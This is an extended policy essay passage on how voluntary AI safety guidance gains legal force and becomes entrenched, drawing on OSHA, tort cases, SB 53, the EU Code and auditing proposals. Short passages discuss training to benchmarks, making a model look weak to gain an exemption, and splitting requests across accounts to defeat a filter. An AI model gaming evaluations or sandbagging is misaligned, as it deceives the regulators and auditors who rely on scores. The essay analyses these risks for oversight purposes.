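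In its brief, the Forum separates voluntary sharing from incident reporting, which it defines as formally notifying a government authority after an event that meets set criteria. It would leave near misses mainly to voluntary channels. It argues that companies would share less if every warning sign could trigger a legal duty, and that too many minor reports could hide the serious ones. Both risks are real, but even chemical companies, after decades of practice, seem to report few of their near misses.

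What counts as an incident matters for revision because a near miss can expose a bad provision as clearly as an accident can. Under a scheme that counts only harm, the case of the malicious code that a maintainer refused in July 2026 might have stayed private. Because the AI Security Institute published a report, other organisations could check their own testing rules against what had gone wrong.

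The Forum warns that today's norms "will be difficult to revise" if a major incident forces people to decide under pressure. It could make its guidance easier to revise without publishing anything dangerous. When shared information shows that a provision has failed, the Forum could withdraw or change it and add a dated note such as "Two members found that attackers could defeat this filter by splitting requests across accounts." Other developers would then know to stop relying on the filter, even if they never learned the exact method.

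## When law, insurers and auditors rely on guidance

If the Frontier Model Forum withdrew a faulty provision, engineers who follow its work would soon know, but a law, an insurance policy or a customer's contract might still refer to the old version. Regulators, courts and buyers need some measure of good practice, and using an existing text is easier than conducting a new investigation. Their reliance gives companies a reason to follow the guidance, sometimes even after the evidence no longer supports it.

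### How industry texts gained force in chemical plants

The US Process Safety Management rule of 1992 leaves most engineering details to the employer. The employer must document that its equipment complies with "recognized and generally accepted good engineering ..." (RAGAGEP), and must follow such practices when inspecting and testing that equipment. OSHA's *RAGAGEP in Process Safety Management Enforcement* (2016), a memorandum to inspectors, explains which texts can count. They include codes that states and cities have adopted, documents from bodies with broadly representative committees, and pamphlets from narrower trade groups such as the Chlorine Institute. A company's internal standards can count too, if they reflect accepted practice. OSHA does not rank these sources. The employer chooses which to follow, and inspectors judge the plant against that choice.

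The choice between "shall" and "should" in an industry text has legal consequences. If an employer departs from a "shall" provision in the text it has chosen to follow, OSHA presumes a violation, although the employer may explain why its own approach is accepted practice. If the provision uses "should", OSHA presumes that following it is acceptable but does not presume that departing from it is a violation. RP 941, the American Petroleum Institute's guidance on steel in hot hydrogen, used "shall" only once, so under this policy a refinery could have departed from almost all of it without OSHA presuming a violation.

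A committee writing an AI safety guide could therefore reserve "shall" for provisions backed by strong evidence, such as keeping complete logs, even if no law yet refers to the guide.

### What courts make of industry custom

American courts also look at industry practice in negligence cases, where the injured party has to show that the defendant took less care than a reasonable person would have. The best-known ruling on whether industry practice determines what care is reasonable concerns two tugboats.

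In March 1928, the tugs *Montrose* and *Hooper* each lost a coal barge they were towing in a gale off the New Jersey coast. Other tugs had heard a forecast by radio and taken shelter, but the radios on these two belonged to crew members and did not work. In *The T. J. Hooper*, Hand (1932) upheld a finding that the tugs were unseaworthy. He wrote that a whole industry may "have unduly lagged" in adopting useful new equipment, and that courts must decide what care requires.

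The principle went further than the case required. Whitney's *The T.J. Hooper*, an abridgement for economics students, includes the judge's finding that coastal tugs had no custom on radios: "some had them, some did not". The court could therefore have ruled against the tugs without deciding what would happen if every owner had gone without a radio. Later judges still adopted the broader principle. Syfert's *The Tj Hooper*, an index of rulings that cite the case, lists a 1999 decision about a train derailment in Ohio.

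Hurwitz and Lu (2026), in *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation*, surveyed reported rulings to see how courts treat written standards. Judges almost never regarded compliance as conclusive, and rarely regarded noncompliance as enough by itself. The judges asked whether the standard applied to this defendant and this risk, and whether it reflected what people knew at the time. In a case about a crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, the judge let the company cite an engineering standard that defines levels of driving automation, but the jury still ordered Tesla to pay more than $240 million.

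The sample was fairly small and included only reported decisions, so it is better evidence of how judges reason than of how often a standard changes the outcome. Hurwitz and Lu expect courts to use AI standards as evidence and not as a safe harbour, because committees are writing the standards before there is a record of accidents to learn from.

Guidance can also be used as evidence against the companies that wrote it, because lawyers use standards to show what a defendant knew and when. For example, an injured person could cite the Forum's warning that a filter may make the same errors as its model as evidence that the Forum's members knew of the weakness. A company's lawyers may therefore want fewer warnings in a guide, even though engineers need them.

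A statute carries more legal weight than voluntary guidance. According to Lawfare, courts often treat breaking a statute as strong or even conclusive evidence of negligence if the statute was meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. A provision can therefore gain much more force when a legislature copies it from guidance into law, even if the evidence for it hasn't changed.

### What AI law asks of guidance

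The main legal and commercial routes for AI guidance differ in how much a company gains by following it.

| Text | Its role | What a company gains |
|---|---|---|
| Industry best practices under California's SB 53 | Large developers must publish how they approach them | No automatic protection |
| EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice | A voluntary way to demonstrate compliance with the AI Act | Less paperwork and more certainty, but no conclusive proof |
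| European harmonised standards | Technical detail for the AI Act | A presumption of compliance with the requirements they cover |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | A basis for certifying how an organisation manages AI | A certificate to show customers |

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) places its main duties on developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Each must publish a framework describing its approach to ten subjects, including how it incorporates "national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". The wording seems to allow a developer to explain that it has incorporated very few of these.

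The duty becomes stricter once a developer publishes its framework. The developer must then comply with it, and the state's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for each violation. OSHA likewise holds an employer to a text the employer chose, but that text must reflect generally accepted practice. SB 53 has no such minimum. A developer that copies a demanding provision from a Forum brief takes on a legal duty that a competitor avoids by leaving the provision out. The developer can later weaken its framework if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

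An earlier version of the bill would have required yearly outside audits of whether developers followed their own protocols. The audits would have started in 2030 to give the new auditing industry time to grow, according to a California Assembly analysis. The enacted law only requires developers to describe how they use outside assessors and summarise how far those assessors took part.

SB 53 could make federal guidance on incident reporting binding more directly. California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal guidance document if it is roughly as strict as the state's own reporting rules, or stricter. A developer that chooses to follow the document instead of those rules would violate California law if it failed to comply with the document.

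The European Union published its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in July 2025. For developers, signing the Code involves less administrative work and gives more legal certainty than showing compliance with the AI Act by other methods, according to the law firm AKD's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. They may still use other methods, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. The European Commission's enforcement powers, which include the power to demand access to a model, took effect on 2 August 2026.

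The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) requires signatories to ensure that the evaluations in a full risk assessment have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. An evaluation has internal validity if its result reflects the thing under test and not a flaw in the procedure. Eight months before the Code appeared, Paskov, Berglund and Smith (2024) found no quality standards for such evaluations and proposed these three aims and a fourth, portability. The Code therefore gives legal weight to aims that evaluators have few settled methods for meeting.

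Signatories must also use elicitation that is at least "state-of-the-art" and matches what the relevant attackers could achieve. This wording keeps the Code from becoming obsolete as techniques improve. But someone has to decide what the state of the art is, and a developer under investigation would probably cite an industry brief. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggested that the Code could also shape expectations outside Europe.

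Harmonised standards are European standards that the Commission requests in support of a law. Under Article 40 of the AI Act, a company that follows one is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to finish the first set by April 2025, but they missed the deadline. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the Act's rules for high-risk systems, partly because the standards were not ready. The committees plan to adopt some ISO/IEC standards directly, according to Roberts and Ziosi, but others were inadequate for the Act, so companies may face different European and international standards.

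The delay leaves companies without technical detail, but it also gives the committees more time to test provisions. Because these provisions will carry more legal force than the Code, companies would find it harder to depart from any that are mistaken.

Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees described low uptake of international AI standards, except for ISO/IEC 42001. That standard covers how an organisation manages AI, so a certificate does not show that any particular model is safe. Interviewees thought that certifying organisations might work better than certifying models, because a developer may change a model soon after an assessor approves it. A certificate for an organisation lasts longer partly because it covers management practices, which are less directly connected to the danger than the model is.

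Insurers could enforce guidance without a new law, as they did with boilers. Some have instead asked governments to decide whether they may exclude AI risks from their policies. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that governments decide quickly, and that AI buyers require leading developers to carry insurance that explicitly covers AI risks.

An insurer has a good reason to correct a bad standard because it pays for the accidents, but it has to see accidents first. Suppose an insurer covers ten developers, each with a 1 per cent chance a year of causing a major loss. It would expect one such claim every ten years, which is far too few to learn whether certified developers are safer. Until it had more data, it would probably base premiums on certificates and audits. That could make certificates and audits commercially necessary without the insurer knowing whether they predicted losses.

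### Five ways that guidance can become entrenched

AI law is too new to provide examples of people relying on one practice for many years, so the clearest examples come from older industries. Some provisions in the AI texts could have similar effects.

A law may rely on a text as it stood on a certain date, as OSHA's rule did for its list of reactive chemicals. OSHA's policy on good engineering practice is more flexible, but when a committee issues a stricter edition, a plant need not upgrade unless the new text states that it applies retroactively. The employer must still document that the older equipment is safe. OSHA can also decide that a published provision no longer reflects good practice, and has done so.

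AI rules often fix a number, such as the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ training calculations. The chairs who drafted the Code's safety chapter assumed its duties would apply to only 5 to 15 developers, and warned in a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu that the threshold might soon fail.

The Code also relies on release dates in deciding when a signatory can skip an outside evaluation. The signatory can skip one for a new model that is no riskier than a "safe reference model". An older model can qualify as a reference if it went on the market before the Code was published, the developer knows it well, and the developer has no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. The release date is not evidence of safety, though the other two conditions help.

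A reader can detect this kind of entrenchment by comparing dates. It is a warning sign when a company defends a practice by citing an edition of the guidance that has been replaced, or a reference model that nobody has re-examined with newer tests.

**Protection from liability.** When federal regulators have set requirements for a medical device, US law can block claims that the manufacturer should have done more. Hurwitz and Lu cite *Riegel v. Medtronic*, a 2008 Supreme Court ruling, as an example of how adopted standards come to define liability. Such a rule removes the pressure that the tugboat case put on lagging industries.

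California's SB 53 leaves existing legal remedies in place, and the EU Code's opening objectives state that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Ball (2025) goes further, proposing that developers receive protection from liability for customers' misuse of their models in return for opting in to certification by government-authorised private bodies.

Tying legal protection to a particular test can discourage a developer from switching to a better one. Suppose misuse would cost a developer $10 million a year in claims, and certification removes that liability but requires a particular test. A better test costs $1 million more and would prevent $4 million of the harm. If the developer switches and loses its certificate, it pays $6 million in claims and an extra $1 million for testing, leaving it $7 million worse off. It could keep the certificate by running both tests, but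 it would then pay for the better test as well without saving any money.

There is a serious case for some legal protection, because the threat of liability can discourage developers from investigating and disclosing poorly understood risks, as the ALI Adviser describes. A company that finds a weakness creates evidence that a plaintiff may later use. *Frontier AI Auditing* therefore proposes narrow protection for good-faith safety research and auditing, provided it follows established practice. Protecting the search for problems seems safer than protecting whoever used an approved method. If a law does protect users of an approved method, it should equally protect users of a method shown to work better.

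The warning sign is developers publishing research on a better method but still using the approved one in their own safety tests.

Auditors can confirm that a file exists much more easily than they can confirm that a safeguard works. The consultants at Anacortes, for example, worked mainly from the heat exchanger's design temperatures. When inspectors write a citation under OSHA's equipment rule, the agency tells them to cite the failure to document compliance, though they must also describe the hazard.

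The EU Code gives 20 business days as an example of enough time for most evaluations. Auditors could easily misuse this figure, and it may become a default, like the example failure rates that fuel-depot analysts copied. If nearly every evaluation starts to last exactly 20 business days, whether it tests short questions or agents on long tasks, evaluators are probably choosing the length to match the figure. Another bad sign would be a run of audits that found only missing or late documents and never a failed safeguard.

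**Training towards the test.** When a score has legal or commercial value, a company has a reason to improve the score without improving what it measures. In 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had sold diesel cars with software that recognised an emissions test and cut pollution during it. AI developers might produce a similar result without intending to cheat, by choosing the training methods that score best on a named benchmark. Abdu and Jacobs point out that the companies that help design AI evaluations also use them in marketing and as evidence in debates over regulation.

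The Code's exemption for models no riskier than a reference model gives developers a reason to make a new model look weak, because it must score no higher than the reference on all the relevant lightweight benchmarks. The Code limits this by requiring benchmarks that are at least state-of-the-art and a wide safety margin for uncertainty.

An evaluator can look for the problem by writing a fresh test to the same specification. If a safety score rises from 70 to 90 on the named test but stays at 70 on the fresh one, the developer has probably trained towards the named test, or its questions have leaked. When the tests measure a dangerous capability, it is suspicious if the score falls on the named test but stays steady on the fresh one.

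Money and skills already invested in a method can make it hard to replace. Airliner manufacturers had already designed aircraft around N-version programming when experiments cast doubt on it. Money already spent shouldn't affect a decision. If a company has spent $5 million on a testing system, and a $1 million replacement would bring benefits worth $3 million, the company should replace it. But the manager who chose the old system may not want to admit the mistake, and auditors trained to inspect it may lose work.

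The people best placed to revise a standard are often those who have put the most work into it. One of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees estimated that a newcomer needs more than 18 months to become comfortable with the process. Another said that large technology companies pay people to work on standards for 80 hours a week, while civil society experts struggle to find five. Objections to a revision are suspect if they concern only the effort and expense of changing, and nobody defends the old practice on its merits.

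### Would companies follow guidance without legal pressure?

One response is to keep guidance purely voluntary, since all five mechanisms depend on outsiders relying on it. The objection is that companies would ignore it, because their models work without a shared safety standard. Roberts and Ziosi conclude that standards of this kind typically need regulatory, reputational or commercial incentives, and their interviewees reported low uptake, which supports this.

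Some evidence counts against the claim that uptake of standards is low. Developers published safety frameworks before SB 53 required them, and companies have sought certification to ISO/IEC 42001. The claim also rests on insiders' reports, because no public dataset shows who follows which standard. But the California Legislature found that not all developers' voluntary reporting was consistent and sufficient, which suggests that companies are more willing to publish a document than to accept a common standard for it.

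Legal pressure can spread a practice quickly, whether or not the practice is useful. Wilhelm Röntgen demonstrated medical X-rays in 1895, when many doctors were still wary of them. Within two years, American courts began to accept X-ray images as evidence. Surgeons soon received advice to use X-rays in difficult cases, even if mainly for their own legal protection. X-rays were useful to doctors, but they spread partly because of their value in court.

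Guidance would still be used in court even if it were kept out of legislation. Ramakrishnan argues that until regulation is stronger, the most capable AI will be governed largely by the law on liability for injuries. Judges and juries will need some account of reasonable care, and lawyers will offer them whatever guidance exists.

Once others rely on guidance, it matters who can change it. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) criticises the California law for lacking a way to stay current, and argues that federal agencies should be able to set and enforce standards. From January 2027 a California department must review some of SB 53's definitions every year, but it can only recommend changes to the Legislature. An agency that could revise standards itself could correct mistakes sooner, but it would need enough expertise to recognise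 them and enough independence to correct them even when companies preferred the old text.

Until such an agency exists, a legislature can limit the damage by giving some provisions more legal force than others. It could make record-keeping and disclosure mandatory, since these remain useful when a test goes out of date. For a particular testing method, it could create a presumption that either side may rebut with evidence, much as OSHA does with "shall". It could also set a date for that presumption to expire.

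### Auditing what a developer claims

*Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January 2026, proposes that auditors compare a developer's practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice, and also verify the developer's specific claims about safety and security. Verifying those claims gives auditors a way to find unforeseen problems that the guidance does not cover.

Suppose a developer claims that testers found no way past its safeguards in 3,000 trials. That might satisfy a checklist item on whether the developer tests its safeguards, but an auditor checking the claim would request the logs, confirm which version was running and repeat some of the trials. If the true failure rate were 0.1 per cent, the highest rate plausible given the claim, 100 repeated trials would produce at least one bypass in about one audit in 10, and at least two in only about one in 200. Two bypasses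 would therefore be strong evidence that the claim was wrong or that the safeguards had changed.

The proposal defines four levels of assurance. At the lowest, the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on information from the company. At the second, the near-term goal for leading developers, auditors see more non-public information and examine the company as a whole. At the highest, they could rule out significant deception by the company, but neither of the top two levels is feasible yet. Each audit conclusion would state the conditions under which it holds and would lapse automatically if they changed. A certificate could therefore expire before its printed date if the developer replaced the model.

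Auditors would choose their own measures instead of accepting the developer's, to keep the audits from becoming what the proposal calls a "checkbox exercise". A separate body would oversee the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation. Several contributors work for organisations that might carry out or sell such audits, including METR, Apollo Research and the AI Underwriting Company. Their experience is useful, but they also have an interest in demand for audits.

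Checking claims shares a weakness with SB 53, in that a developer can reduce its exposure by claiming less. An auditor can verify almost nothing in a statement like "We take biological risks seriously." Consensus guidance could set a minimum by listing the claims every developer must make, such as which version it tested, which attacks it tried, how many trials it ran and how many succeeded. The committee would not need to know what failure rate is acceptable, and an auditor could still catch a false answer.
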